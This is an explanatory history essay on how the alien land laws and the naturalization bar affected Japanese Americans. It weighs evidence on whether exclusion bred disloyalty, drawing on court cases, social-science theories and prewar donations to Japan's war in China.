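# Japanese American Loyalty, the Alien Land Laws and Wartime Property Loss

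## Who were the Issei and Nisei, and what did the land laws forbid?

For about four decades, state laws kept Japanese immigrants on the West Coast of the United States from owning farmland. California passed the best known of these alien land laws in 1913 and tightened it in 1920, and more than a dozen other states passed their own. In 1942, a few months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the federal government removed citizens and aliens of Japanese descent from the coast and confined them in inland camps. Families lost farms, shops, homes and years of income.

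Officials defended the removal as a precaution against espionage and sabotage. That defence raises the question of whether shutting people out of land and citizenship made them disloyal to the United States. The evidence includes their conduct before the war, a 1943 loyalty questionnaire, several thousand renunciations of citizenship, army service, and the response to later redress. Interpreting it requires knowing what the laws forbade and to whom they applied.

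### Two generations

The Issei (Japanese for "first generation") were the immigrants, most of whom arrived between 1885 and 1924. The Nisei, the second generation, were their children born in the United States. Nisei who spent part of their schooling in Japan and then came back were called Kibei.

The 1880 census counted 148 people of Japanese descent in the United States. By 1900, about 10,000 lived on the West Coast, according to *No Right to Own?* (Aoki, 1998), a legal history of the land laws. Many came from farming families. In 1873, Japan had begun taxing land by its value instead of its harvest, and 367,000 farmers lost their land between 1883 and 1890.

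Furuya's *From Sojourner to Small Farmer* describes most Issei who came before 1908 as sojourners who hoped to make money quickly and go home; by 1913 they were becoming settlers, with businesses and several thousand small farms. The Gentlemen's Agreement of 1907–08 contributed to this change. Japan agreed to stop issuing passports to new labourers bound for the United States, but wives could still join husbands already there. White Californians had expected Japanese settlement to end, but instead they saw Japanese families with American children. Congress cut off immigration from Japan altogether in 1924, so by 1940 the Issei were ageing and most Nisei were still young.

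The 1940 census counted 126,947 people of Japanese descent on the US mainland, about 47,000 of them immigrants and 80,000 born in the country. Nearly nine in ten lived in the three Pacific coast states: 93,717 in California, 14,565 in Washington and 4,071 in Oregon. *Personal Justice Denied*, the 1982 report of the federal Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, found that 45% of people of Japanese descent with jobs in those states grew crops and another 18% sold or transported food.

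### The bar on naturalization

The law separated the generations through naturalization, the process by which an immigrant becomes a citizen. Congress limited naturalization to "free white persons" in 1790 and added people of African birth or descent in 1870, which still excluded Asians. In 1922 the Supreme Court ended any remaining doubt about the Japanese when it ruled in *Ozawa v. United States* that they could not naturalize. *Lessons from California's Historical Alien Land Law* (Ong, Ong and Pech, 2024) traces this history in detail.

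The Supreme Court had held in 1898, in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, that children born in the country to immigrants were citizens, even if their parents could never be. An Issei farmer who had lived in California for thirty years was still a subject of Japan with no way to gain the vote, while his California-born daughter was a citizen from birth. Congress did not lift the bar on Japanese immigrants becoming citizens until 1952.

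States that wanted to keep the Issei off the land used this distinction to avoid mentioning Japan. Their laws applied to "aliens ineligible to citizenship", a phrase Aoki calls a "disingenuous euphemism". In practice, it covered only Asian immigrants.

### California's laws of 1913 and 1920

The 1913 law gave immigrants who could naturalize the same rights in real property as citizens. All others had only the rights granted by a treaty between the United States and their own country. The commercial treaty of 1911 let Japanese immigrants own or lease houses, factories and shops, and lease land for homes and business, but it did not mention farmland. They therefore could not own farmland, though the 1913 law did let them lease it for up to three years. Land that an ineligible alien acquired in breach of the law passed to the state, a penalty called escheat, once the attorney general had won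 a suit for it.

The State Assembly passed the bill by 72 votes to 3. Ulysses Webb, the attorney general and one of its drafters, told a San Francisco audience that the law would "limit their presence by curtailing their privileges", because people who could not acquire land would not come in large numbers or stay for long. In a later court brief, he argued that the American farm could not compete with farms run by "Orientals", and that conflict was even more certain if the newcomers farmed more efficiently.

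Californians were calling the Issei disloyal before they took away their right to own land. Aoki dates the suspicion to the turn of the century and especially to Japan's victory over Russia in 1905, after which newspapers and politicians described Japanese farmers as soldiers in disguise, waiting on the emperor's command. Because these accusations came before the land laws, they cannot be evidence of how the laws later affected anyone's loyalty.

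The 1913 law was a weak barrier from the start. Many families bought land in the names of their citizen children or held it through companies and friends, and they renewed three-year leases as these ran out. Japanese holdings in California grew from 194,799 acres in 1910 to 458,056 in 1920, though families owned only 74,769 of those acres and worked the rest under leases, shares or contracts.

The law still did some harm. Aoki quotes the historian Yuji Ichioka on a 1917 critique by Chiba Toyoji, the managing director of a Japanese farmers' association. Chiba observed that a three-year lease discouraged farmers from planting fruit trees or vines, which take longer than that to become profitable, and pushed them towards speculative one-year crops. In the few cases where an owner died with the deed still in his own name, the land sold at public auction for 30 to 40% below the market price.

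By 1920 the growth in acreage was common knowledge. Veterans' groups, small farmers and two newspaper chains campaigned for a tougher law, which California's voters approved by about three to one, with a majority in every county.

| What could an Issei farmer do? | Under the 1913 law | After the 1920 initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Own farmland | No | No |
| Lease farmland | Yes, for up to three years | No |
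| Work another person's land under a cropping contract | Yes | In dispute until 1923, then no |
| Hold shares in a company that owned farmland | Yes, if ineligible aliens held no majority | No |
| Act as guardian of a citizen child's farmland | Yes | No, until a state court ruling of 1922 |
| Own or rent a house or shop | Yes, by treaty | Yes, by treaty |

A cropping contract was an agreement to plant and harvest someone else's land in return for a share of the crop. The guardianship ban was the initiative's one early failure in court. In May 1922 the California Supreme Court decided in the Yano case that a Japanese father could be guardian of land belonging to his citizen daughter. This doctrine left open the most important route around the law. Higgs (1978) notes in *Landless by Law* that California courts upheld the doctrine again in the 1930s.

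The initiative made that route and others riskier. If an ineligible alien paid for land and another person took the title, the courts were to presume that both meant to evade the law. People who conspired to transfer land illegally faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. Under amendments in 1923 and 1927, land passed to the state at the moment of the illegal transaction rather than after a successful suit. The amendments also let county district attorneys, as well as the attorney general, bring cases, and required defendants to prove their citizenship if it was in dispute.

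### The other states and the Supreme Court

Washington passed its own law in 1921. Nishinoiri's *Japanese farms in Washington* reports that Japanese farming there had just peaked, with more than a thousand farmers on over 25,000 acres, and that more than half of this land had been woods, marsh or waste before they cleared it. Ong and colleagues list fourteen states besides California that enacted similar laws, including Oregon, Arizona, Idaho, Texas and Louisiana, though other lists differ by a state or two. Several of these states had few Japanese farmers. Utah, Wyoming and Arkansas adopted their laws only during the Second World War, when the federal government had built camps in or near those states.

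The U.S. Supreme Court decided four challenges to the land laws within eight days in November 1923, and the landowners and farmers lost all of them. *Terrace v. Thompson* concerned the Terraces, American citizens who wanted to lease farmland near Seattle to a Japanese immigrant named Nakatsuka. They argued that Washington State's land law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection, as well as the treaty with Japan. The Court rejected every argument. It had earlier protected the right of aliens to earn a living in ordinary occupations, but it treated control of farmland as a privilege that a state could withhold. *Porterfield v. Webb* extended the result to California's law.

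A week later, the Supreme Court decided the two cases about looser arrangements. In *Webb v. O'Brien* (1923), a Californian named O'Brien and a Japanese farmer named Inouye wanted to sign a four-year cropping contract for ten acres. Inouye would keep half the crop and could house himself and his workers on the land. A lower court had sided with them because the initiative did not expressly forbid such contracts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, reasoning that even if the contract did not transfer an interest in land, it gave Inouye much the same use and control as a lease would have. In *Frick v. Webb* (1923), the justices refused to let a citizen sell a Japanese buyer 28 shares in a company that owned 2,200 acres of farmland. Seattle's prosecuting attorney told the *Seattle Times*, in *Alien Land Ban Tightened!* (1923), that the cropping ruling had removed one of the biggest obstacles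 to successful prosecution.

Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the Court, rested the decisions partly on loyalty. In *Terrace* he reasoned that a person who was not a citizen and could not become one had no interest in the state's welfare and no power to work for it. In *O'Brien* he added that the "allegiance of the farmers to the state directly affects its strength and safety".

This reasoning was circular. Congress had denied the Issei citizenship because of their race. The Court took their lack of citizenship to mean that they had no stake in the state, then allowed the state to deny them land, which is about the largest stake a farmer can have. Butler predicted how people without citizenship would feel, but he cited no disloyal conduct and supported the prediction only by calling it obvious.

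### Did the 1920 law drive farmers off the land?

Japanese holdings in California fell by about a third, from 458,056 acres in 1920 to 307,966 in 1925, according to the Japanese American National Museum's *Alien Land Laws*, part of a 1992 exhibition catalogue. The timing fits both the new law and the farm slump after the First World War, and scholars have long disagreed about which caused the decline.

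There is good reason to doubt that the law had much effect. Higgs cites a count of 16 reported escheat cases in California between 1920 and 1940, though others probably ended in the lower courts and went unreported. He also quotes letters from the historian Masakazu Iwata, whose father farmed in southern California. In the 1920s the father may have needed a white banker friend to sign his lease papers, but by the end of the decade he was renting land on an oral promise, apparently without trouble.

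In *Important or Impotent?* (2004), the economist Masao Suzuki concludes that the 1920 law hurt Japanese farmers and that the economic downturn cannot fully explain their losses. He compared census data on Japanese American farming with data on farm tenure, farm product prices and land prices, which are listed in an earlier version of the study, *Impotent or Important?* (2000). His sources include an annual index of California farm prices, wages and land values from 1910 to 1935, and monthly prices for the vegetables that Japanese farmers typically grew for market. A downturn hurts farmers through lower prices, which affect everyone who grows the same crops. If the downturn alone explained the Japanese decline, prices should have fallen far enough to account for it, but Suzuki finds that they did not. The census figures also show a decline over both the short and the long run.

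The land laws could have reduced Japanese farmers' acreage even though prosecutors seldom used them. In a 1998 draft that Aoki quotes, Suzuki suggested that the laws worked by weakening Japanese tenants' bargaining position, because landowners knew these tenants were legally vulnerable and could charge them more. Higgs's research had found that Japanese farmers paid higher rents than white ones. Suzuki's explanation is worth taking seriously because it fits both the small number of suits and the large fall in acreage.

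The law does not necessarily explain all of the decline in Japanese farming that the slump leaves unexplained. After immigration ended in 1924, no young Issei arrived to replace those who retired, died or went back to Japan. Higgs reports that the rural Japanese alien population fell from 18,479 in 1920 to 8,915 in 1940. Some may have left the countryside because of the land law, but ageing would have reduced their numbers anyway. The 1920 law probably made Japanese farming smaller and more expensive than it would otherwise have been, but it is hard to say by how much.

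Evidence on housing is less direct. Ong and colleagues compared home ownership in California using the censuses from 1910 to 1940. In 1940, 15% of Asian household heads owned their homes, against 45% of non-Hispanic whites, and a wide gap remained after the researchers allowed for earnings, age, sex and place of birth. They see the land law as one cause, but the gap is a better measure of discrimination in general than of this law's effect. The 1911 treaty protected the right of Japanese immigrants to own houses, the Asian group in the study also includes Chinese and Filipino households, who had no such treaty protection, and private covenants kept Asians out of many neighbourhoods regardless of the land law.

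### What they farmed in 1940

Just before the war, Japanese Americans operated 6,118 farms in the three coast states, 84% of them in California. *Personal Justice Denied* values the farms at $72.6 million, with perhaps another $6 million in equipment. They made up 2.2% of all farms in those states but only 0.4% of the farmland. They averaged about 42 acres and were worth $279.96 an acre, compared with $37.94 for all farms.

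Part of that sevenfold difference arises because Japanese American farmers cultivated three of every four of their acres, while only one in four acres of all farmland was in crops and much of the rest was pasture and range. Assigning all of the value to cultivated acres shrinks the gap to roughly two and a half to one. The remaining gap reflects their specialization in fruit, vegetables and flowers, and the two or more harvests a year they often took from the same ground. In 1940, according to figures Aoki cites, they grew 95% of California's fresh snap beans, 67% of its fresh tomatoes and 44% of its onions. In Los Angeles County they handled $16 million of a flower trade worth $25 million a year. Lin and Peri, in *How the 1942 Japanese Exclusion Impacted U.S. Agriculture*, describe them as better educated and more specialized than US-born farmers in the region.

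The $72.6 million is the value of all the farms that Japanese Americans operated, including land that belonged to white landlords, so it doesn't measure what the families owned or could lose. Partly because of the land laws, many families' main assets were a crop in the ground, a truck, some machinery and an informal understanding with a landowner. These were hard to sell in a week and hard to prove in a claim years later.

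### Timeline, 1913–1988

- **1913:** California bars "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland.
- **1920:** California's voters ban farm leases to them as well.
- **1922:** The Supreme Court rules in *Ozawa* that Japanese immigrants cannot naturalize.
- **1923:** The Court upholds the land laws of California and Washington.
- **1924:** Congress ends immigration from Japan.
- **1941:** Japan attacks Pearl Harbor on December 7.
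- **1942:** The Army removes Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and a new civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority (WRA), opens ten camps.
- **1943:** The Army and the WRA put a loyalty questionnaire to adults in the camps; the WRA moves those it classes as disloyal to the camp at Tule Lake, California.
- **1944:** Congress makes it possible for citizens to renounce their citizenship on US soil in wartime.
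- **1945:** The Army lifts the ban on returning to the coast.
- **1946:** The WRA closes Tule Lake, the last of its camps.
- **1948:** The Supreme Court sides with a Nisei landowner in *Oyama v. California*, and Congress passes a law to pay claims for lost property.
- **1952:** Congress opens naturalization to the Issei, and California's Supreme Court strikes down the state's land law.
- **1956:** California's voters repeal it.
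- **1988:** Congress apologizes for the incarceration and grants $20,000 to each survivor.

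## How could exclusion from land lead to disloyalty, and what would show it?

The Supreme Court upheld the land laws in 1923 partly because it predicted that people who could not become citizens would have no interest in the welfare of the state. If the Court was right, exclusion should have affected what the Issei and their children felt, said or did. Testing this first requires a definition of loyalty.

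### Four meanings of loyalty

Loyalty can mean a feeling of attachment to a country, a declaration such as an oath or an answer on a form, or obedience to the country's laws. In wartime it may mean only refusing to help the enemy. Disaffection is a loss of trust in a government or of attachment to it, whether or not anyone acts on that loss. A disloyal act is conduct that helps an enemy, such as espionage or sabotage.

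People often have one kind of loyalty without another. An Issei father who put a farm in his daughter's name was working around California's land law, perhaps because he meant to live in California permanently. A farmer who bitterly resented the state could still pay his taxes and never consider helping Japan. A Nisei who answered no to Question 28 of the 1943 questionnaire, which asked for allegiance to the United States, might have been protesting against confinement, and a competent spy would have answered yes.

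Wartime officials blurred these distinctions. The historian Mae Ngai writes that the WRA's administrators did not think Japanese Americans were disloyal by race but did treat cultural assimilation as a sign of loyalty. Yet a Buddhist who spoke little English could be as attached to the country as a Methodist who played baseball. In an abstract reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Muller on the Wounding of Japanese American Loyalty* (2019), the law professor Eric Muller writes that the government presumed people disloyal, confined them, and only then investigated their loyalty to decide who could leave.

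The Justice Department had already had trouble judging the loyalty of the aliens it arrested. *Personal Justice Denied* concludes that judging loyalty by interrogation is speculative without evidence of particular acts. The FBI and the department's Alien Enemy Control Unit disagreed over how strict the standard should be, and by August 1942 the department recognized that some of its decisions had been arbitrary.

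US law barred the Issei from becoming citizens, so they remained subjects of Japan, and their affection for Japan was not a betrayal of the United States. Only a disloyal act, or disaffection among those who had once trusted the United States, would help show whether exclusion from land made them disloyal.

### From exclusion to a disloyal act

The claim that the land laws made people disloyal depends on three steps, each of which can fail: exclusion causes grievance, grievance weakens attachment, and people with weak attachment commit disloyal acts when they have the opportunity.

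Exclusion may cause little grievance if people can get around it. A tenant who could rent land on an oral promise may have seldom thought about the law. Grievance also depends on whom people compare themselves with. An Issei farmer could compare himself with the white owner across the road, or with relatives in Japan, where hundreds of thousands of farmers had lost their land. He might also have blamed California's politicians rather than the United States, although Congress had barred him from citizenship and the Supreme Court had approved the result.

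A person with a grievance against a country may stay attached to it for other reasons, such as children, friends, a church or a business. Complaint can even be a sign of attachment, because someone who sues for equal treatment is relying on the country's Constitution.

The last step, from resentment to disloyal acts, requires the most. Losing faith in the United States would not by itself make someone support imperial Japan. Even a committed supporter would have needed useful information to pass on or a useful target to damage, some contact with Japanese agents, and a willingness to put a family at risk. Evidence of resentment therefore can't show that anyone was dangerous, and exclusion could have weakened people's attachment to the United States even if none of them committed disloyal acts.

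### Four theories

The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr offered the best-known account of how grievance arises, the theory of relative deprivation, which he published in 1970 and revisited in *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011). Relative deprivation is the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. A prosperous farmer who cannot get a deed to his fields may therefore feel more deprived than a poor farmer who expects nothing better.

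Gurr never thought discontent alone was enough to cause rebellion. He also considered whether people believed political action was justified and useful, and how their capacity to organize compared with the government's capacity to repress or redirect their anger. He later gave more weight to group identity and withdrew his early assumption that violent reactions to injustice were non-rational.

His theory implies that unequal treatment could have angered the Nisei more than their parents, even though the land laws did not bar the Nisei from owning land. They had grown up as citizens and may have expected more. The theory is easy to fit to a case after the fact, because there is nearly always someone with whom an aggrieved group might have compared itself. Walker and Smith report in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* that many direct tests of the idea had disappointing results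 and that it had fallen into disrepute by the 1980s.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that dissatisfied members of a failing firm, club or state can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaint more time to work. The Issei could not vote, but they could petition, form associations and go to court. They could also return to Japan.

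If the most disaffected Issei returned to Japan before 1941, those who remained would seem more attached to the United States than all the Issei whom the land laws had affected. But staying does not prove attachment, because some people stayed for their children or because they could not afford to start again.

The political scientist Morton Grodzins drew on the wartime removal of Japanese Americans in a 1946 lecture, "The Erosion of Patriotism". He had worked on a University of California study of the removal as a doctoral student. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *Morton Grodzins*, he argued that repeated abuses weaken and eventually destroy allegiance, and he warned that Black Americans could not be expected to stay devoted to a country that denied them political freedom, decent homes and economic opportunity.

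His 1956 book, *The Loyal and the Disloyal*, argued more generally that people are loyal to a nation largely because of the satisfaction they find in everyday life there, through family, work and the groups they join. Kirkus Reviews (1956) summarizes his view that most people are patriots "either by inclination or default" and that the security measures of the time created more traitors than they uncovered.

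If Grodzins was right, a land law affects loyalty to the extent that it damages daily life. Until 1942, most Japanese American families still had their homes, churches and fields, even if they rented the fields. Removal took away nearly all of this within months. On his account, disaffection should have been modest before 1942 and much greater afterwards.

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin doubt that grievance explains much about who rebels, because many groups have grievances but few have the opportunity and strength to fight a state. Their argument is about civil war, so it applies to Japanese Americans only as far as findings about civil war apply to a small immigrant minority.

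### What cross-national studies have found

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin tested which features of a country predicted that a civil war would start there in a given year. Their data covered 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and included 127 civil wars, each of which killed at least 1,000 people. Poverty was a strong predictor, and $1,000 less income per person was associated with 41% higher annual odds of war. Mountainous terrain, a large population and recent independence also raised the risk.

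Fearon and Laitin found that ethnic diversity had no clear effect on the risk of civil war once they allowed for income, and neither did discrimination against minority languages or religions. Income inequality had no clear effect either, though the data were poor and covered only 108 countries. They explain these results by arguing that a few hundred guerrillas can sustain a war without widespread popular anger if they can hide from a weak government. Collier and Hoeffler reached a similar conclusion in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, which covered wars between 1960 and 1999, but they acknowledged that some of their economic measures might reflect grievance as well as opportunity.

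Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, replied that such studies had measured the wrong kind of inequality. Income gaps between individuals are a poor guide to gaps between ethnic groups, and civil wars are usually fought by groups. They laid maps of where ethnic groups live over a worldwide grid of economic output to estimate each group's output per person (g) and compare it with the national average (G). Their main measure was the square of ln(g/G), which is zero for a group at the average and rises as a group becomes either poorer or richer.

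The data covered about 450 groups a year from 1991 to 2005, or 6,438 group-years, in which 52 conflicts began. In the main models, which left out groups of fewer than 500,000 people, both economic inequality and exclusion from national executive power raised the risk. The coefficients imply that the odds of entering a conflict in a given year were about 2.3 times as high for a group with half the average output as for a group at the average. Political exclusion multiplied the odds by about 3.2. In a simpler model that kept the smaller groups, the 2.3 figure was only about 1.4, which the researchers attribute to unreliable estimates for small populations.

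This is decent evidence that inequality between groups can contribute to war, though 52 outbreaks is a small number. Four years later, Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015) still called the link controversial in *Triangulating horizontal inequality* because group inequality is hard to measure.

Terrorism may be a closer comparison than civil war, since it takes fewer people. *Types of Minority Discrimination and Terrorism* (Piazza, 2012) compared terrorist attacks across countries with the treatment of minorities in politics, the economy, religion and language, and found that only socioeconomic discrimination consistently predicted attacks. But in a 2016 study by Choi and Piazza, summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Minority Groups, Political Exclusion and Terrorism*, the share of a country's population shut out of power on ethnic grounds predicted domestic terrorism better than economic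 discrimination did. The Issei could neither own farmland nor vote, so their case cannot show which kind of exclusion matters more.

None of these studies applies easily to Japanese Americans. In 1940, those on the mainland made up roughly one in a thousand Americans, and the group was about a quarter of the minimum size required in Cederman and colleagues' main models. Even on the West Coast, they worked little of the farmland and lived among white neighbours, so they had no territory from which to fight. They also lived under a rich and powerful government, and on Fearon and Laitin's account they would not have rebelled however they felt.

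The cross-national studies also measured a different outcome from the one officials feared in 1942, which was that individuals would help a foreign enemy. A spy doesn't need a mass movement, so a group's average level of grievance may reveal very little about whether it includes any spies.

### Three tests the case allows

The cross-national work can't settle the matter, but comparisons among Japanese Americans can separate the effect of the land laws from the effect of removal.

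| Comparison | If the land laws caused disaffection | If removal caused it |
|---|---|---|
| People barred from land and people who were not | More among those barred | Little difference among people with similar losses and treatment in 1942 |
| Before and after 1942 | Already visible in the 1920s and 1930s | A sharp rise after removal |
| Places where treatment differed | More where land laws were harsher | More where the government confined people or treated them more harshly |

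The first comparison would work better between Issei farmers and Issei shopkeepers than between Issei and Nisei, who also differed in age, language and nationality. The land laws threatened the farmers' living but not the shopkeepers'. The comparison would still be imperfect, since farmers may have lost more than shopkeepers in 1942. Comparing states is less promising because the three coast states, where most Issei lived, all had land laws.

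The start of any disloyalty is hard to date because the government first used its loyalty questionnaire in 1943, after removal, and nobody had asked the same questions in 1940. Evidence of earlier feeling has to come from what people did and wrote. Even a sharp rise in disloyalty after 1942 would not fully rule out the land laws as a cause, because old resentment might have mattered only once removal persuaded people that their exclusion was permanent. In that case, farmers should have reacted more strongly than shopkeepers who suffered similar losses in 1942.

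Comparing groups that were treated differently offers some help. Refusals on the questionnaire varied widely between camps, and in Hawaii the government never removed the Japanese population as a whole. Neither comparison isolates the effect of treatment, because people in different camps often came from different districts, and in Hawaii people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population.

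### Why quiet conduct is weak evidence of attachment

Good behaviour, on which many defences of Japanese Americans rest, is evidence of attachment to the United States only if disaffected people would have behaved differently. Members of a small, closely watched minority had strong reasons to keep quiet whatever they felt.

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of a group is attached to the country, and that 99.9% of attached people and 99% of disaffected people would commit no disloyal act. Learning that a particular person has done nothing disloyal then raises the chance that the person is attached from 80% to only about 80.1%.

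The conduct of a whole group is more informative. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 people would include 20,000 who were disaffected, and about 200 of those would commit disloyal acts. If a thorough investigation found no such acts, at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong. But investigators couldn't tell whether few people were disaffected or disaffected people almost never acted. Close surveillance makes a clean record better evidence that nobody spied, but worse evidence of how people felt, because it also frightens them into silence.

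For the same reason, silence cannot be evidence of a hidden plot. Sacrifices that fear does not easily explain, such as volunteering for combat from inside a camp or giving up a citizenship one could have kept, are more useful evidence of feeling.

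## How did Japanese Americans respond to exclusion before the war?

Some Issei responded to exclusion by going to court, many found arrangements that let them go on farming, and others left for Japan or its colonies. From 1937, large numbers also sent money and gifts, such as cigarettes, to the Japanese army in China. That support is the best prewar evidence that exclusion turned people towards Japan, but it was not the same as helping Japan against the United States.

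### Lawsuits and departures

Takao Ozawa, who lost the naturalization case of 1922, had made an effort to show his attachment to the United States. He had studied in California, spoke English at home in Honolulu and kept his children off the Japanese consulate's register. The Supreme Court accepted that he was well qualified by character and education, but ruled him ineligible because he was not white. The suits against the land laws failed the next year.

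Issei in Hawaii had more success. When the territory came close to banning Japanese-language schools, they sued, and in 1927 they won in the Supreme Court. The historians Kaoru Ueda and Eiichiro Azuma told interviewer Chris Herhalt that Californians fought over the schools too, but that visible protest took place only in Hawaii. People of Japanese descent made up about 40% of Hawaii's population and less than 2% of California's, so the lack of visible protest on the mainland may reflect small numbers more than contentment.

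Many Japanese Americans left the country. In *Citizens, Immigrants, and the Stateless*, Jin estimates that more than 50,000 Nisei moved to Japan or its empire, and that at least one in four American-born Nisei left the United States during the first half of the twentieth century. One was Yukiko Tashima, born in California's Central Valley, who moved to Japan in 1933 with her mother and three siblings after the family farm went bankrupt. Jin blames both the Depression and anti-Japanese hostility, and adds that the land laws had taken away her parents' right to keep the farm. It is hard to say which mattered most, even for this one family.

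Well over 10,000 of these Nisei came back before the war, but most did not. So many people left that the mainland community may have lost many of its most disaffected members before 1941.

But some migrants left for reasons other than disaffection. Some were children who went with their parents. Others went to study, because education in Japan was cheap in dollars and Nisei graduates struggled to find decent jobs in the United States. About 4,000 young Nisei were studying in large Japanese cities in the mid-1930s, according to *Kyori Sokin, Remittances to Hometowns in Japan from Yokohama Specie Bank*, a study of money transfers from Los Angeles. Jin finds that many migrants were disappointed because people in Japan treated them as foreigners.

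### Did exclusion strengthen ties to Japan?

*Between Two Empires* (Azuma, 2005) describes Japanese Americans as living between American nationality and Japanese racial identity, under pressure from both governments. Historians had long played down the Issei's attachment to Japan. Azuma challenges the assumption, common among postwar writers who condemned the incarceration, that Japanese Americans had felt unqualified allegiance to the United States.

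His later work contains the clearest cases of exclusion pushing people towards the Japanese empire. According to a review in Discover Nikkei (2020), a significant number of Issei gave up on the American West because of its racism, returned to Japan and promoted other places to settle, including Mexico, Manchuria and Taiwan. These men lost their attachment to the United States and worked for a rival power's expansion. But because they left and campaigned, their careers do not show how the farmers who stayed in California felt.

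Yuji Ichioka, the other leading historian of the Issei, argued that nationalism was an understandable response from people whom American law kept permanently Japanese. He also studied the Nisei journalist Kazumaro "Buddy" Uno at length. Discover Nikkei (2012) compares Uno's career with Bill Hosokawa's. Both wrote for the *Far Eastern Review*, a pro-Tokyo newspaper. Uno sided with Japan during the war, while Hosokawa returned to the United States and declared his support for it even after the government confined him at the Heart Mountain camp in Wyoming. Both were citizens who had met the same prejudice, so exclusion alone cannot explain why they chose differently.

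Attachment to Japan can be explained without exclusion. Ueda and Azuma note that many immigrant groups have supported their homelands, and that the subject became taboo for Japanese Americans only because their homeland went to war with the United States. *Parades, Pickets, and Protests* (Humanities, 2007) describes Chinese Americans campaigning for China in the same years. Issei also had reason to prove their worth to people at home through generous gifts, because the elites of prewar Japan often looked down on emigrants.

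Hawaii had no law like California's against Issei owning farmland, yet Japanese immigrant nationalism flourished there in the 1930s, according to the Hoover Institution's *Crafting Japanese Immigrant Nationalism in 1930s' Hawai'i* (2024), which introduces research by Mire Koikari. Women in Hawaii sewed and packed gifts for Japanese soldiers, as women in California did. Issei were barred from citizenship in both places. So if exclusion strengthened ties to Japan, the bar on citizenship is a more likely cause than the land laws, although Hawaii differed from the mainland in many other ways.

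### Support for Japan's war in China

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale war against China in July 1937. Within weeks, Japanese communities on the West Coast were raising "comfort money" for soldiers and packing "comfort bags" of small gifts. The Seattle Times' *'Little Tokyo' Splits Over Orient Crisis* (1937) carried an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles community had raised $25,000 and filled 18,000 bags with cigarettes and candy in ten days.

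In an oral history recorded by Densho, an archive of Japanese American history, a Nisei from the small town of Hood River, Oregon, recalls that his town also sent bags through the Japanese Association in Portland. He says communities in the big cities bought Japanese war bonds and paid for warplanes as well. Members of one Sacramento society gave at least $2 a month to a Japanese army relief fund, according to the notes of an official report reproduced by ibiblio. The society received a telegram of thanks from the Army Department in Tokyo.

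Many Issei regarded giving as a national duty, but social pressure also played a part. *Kyori Sokin* describes community groups competing to raise the most, with local Japanese papers printing the totals and praising the donors. A gift made under those conditions is weak evidence of what the giver felt. A more convincing case in the bank's records is a man who sent 100 yen each to the army and navy relief departments, about $58 in all, and asked the bank not to publish his name.

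The same records show that war donations were only one of the reasons people sent money through the bank. In August 1938 its Los Angeles office handled 753 transfers worth about $27,000 in total, an average of roughly $36. In about half of them the sender and the recipient had the same surname, which suggests that much of the money went to relatives. Other transfers paid for magazine subscriptions or supported children at school.

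Some Issei opposed the war. The man from Hood River remembers a tiny but determined group of Japanese communists who condemned it, and says his father, a Christian and something of a pacifist, also opposed it. He guesses that most Issei felt both pride and dismay. He adds that people who were not allowed to become Americans could hardly be expected to act like Americans.

Japanese farmers in Hood River owned an unusually large amount of land, and Azuma (2017) writes that this made them the prime target of Oregon's exclusionists. They still sent comfort bags, so owning land evidently did not stop people from supporting Japan, although one town is limited evidence.

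The donations were generally legal. The United States was at peace with Japan, and the Issei were Japanese subjects. The Neutrality Act of 1937 restricted loans to warring countries and fundraising for them, but only after the president proclaimed that a state of war existed. Roosevelt never did so for China and Japan, since an arms embargo would have hurt China more. American companies kept selling Japan scrap metal until 1940 and oil until 1941. The government froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which ended ordinary transfers.

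American officials nevertheless came to treat the donations as a warning sign. Before Pearl Harbor, the FBI sorted suspect aliens into three categories. The lowest, "C", included Japanese-language teachers, Buddhist clergy, and people who had merely belonged or given money to ethnic organizations. *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians' *Personal Justice Denied*, records that agents promptly arrested people in all three categories in early December 1941. By February 16, 1942, the Justice Department was holding 2,192 Japanese aliens.

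People could interpret the same society's activities very differently. In another Densho interview, a son describes his father, a 35-year-old farmer with some spare time, collecting donations around the Salinas Valley for an association of Issei men of military age. In January 1942, a naval intelligence officer listed a "Military Service Men's League", probably the same organization or a closely related one, among groups whose members should be detained immediately.

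The surviving evidence is biased in both directions. Educated, fairly wealthy men wrote most of the Japanese-language papers and records, and they had reason to exaggerate the community's devotion to Japan. After the war, Nisei leaders who wanted to show their loyalty to the United States often suppressed the Issei's accounts of the 1930s, and people who had lived through the decade refused to discuss it or edited what they said. The donations show that many Issei wanted Japan to win in China, but not that they wanted it to defeat the United States, where their children lived.

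### The Nisei and the Kibei

The Issei and Nisei were less clearly divided over the China war than the Associated Press suggested. It described a conflict between generations, with the Issei in favour of giving Japan every possible aid and the Nisei in favour of staying out of the war altogether. But one Nisei from Hood River remembers going along with the collections because "we're not going to fight our own parents". Still, few Nisei had their parents' direct ties to Japan.

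The Japanese American Citizens League (JACL), which Nisei professionals and business owners founded in 1929, encouraged its members to prove themselves as Americans. The Seattle Times' *Japanese Buy U.S. Bonds* (1941) shows Treasury officials congratulating Kenji Ito, president of the Seattle chapter, for buying a $500 US defence bond on the league's behalf that July. Within months the government charged Ito with acting as an unregistered agent of Japan, and a jury acquitted him in 1942.

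In January 1942, the Japanese American Citizens League required every member to swear allegiance to the United States and renounce any other. This was after Pearl Harbor, when members had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Many Nisei had also held Japanese citizenship through their parents, and a great many had already given it up. Their renunciation is somewhat better evidence of loyalty than the oath, because it meant losing the right to inherit family property in Japan.

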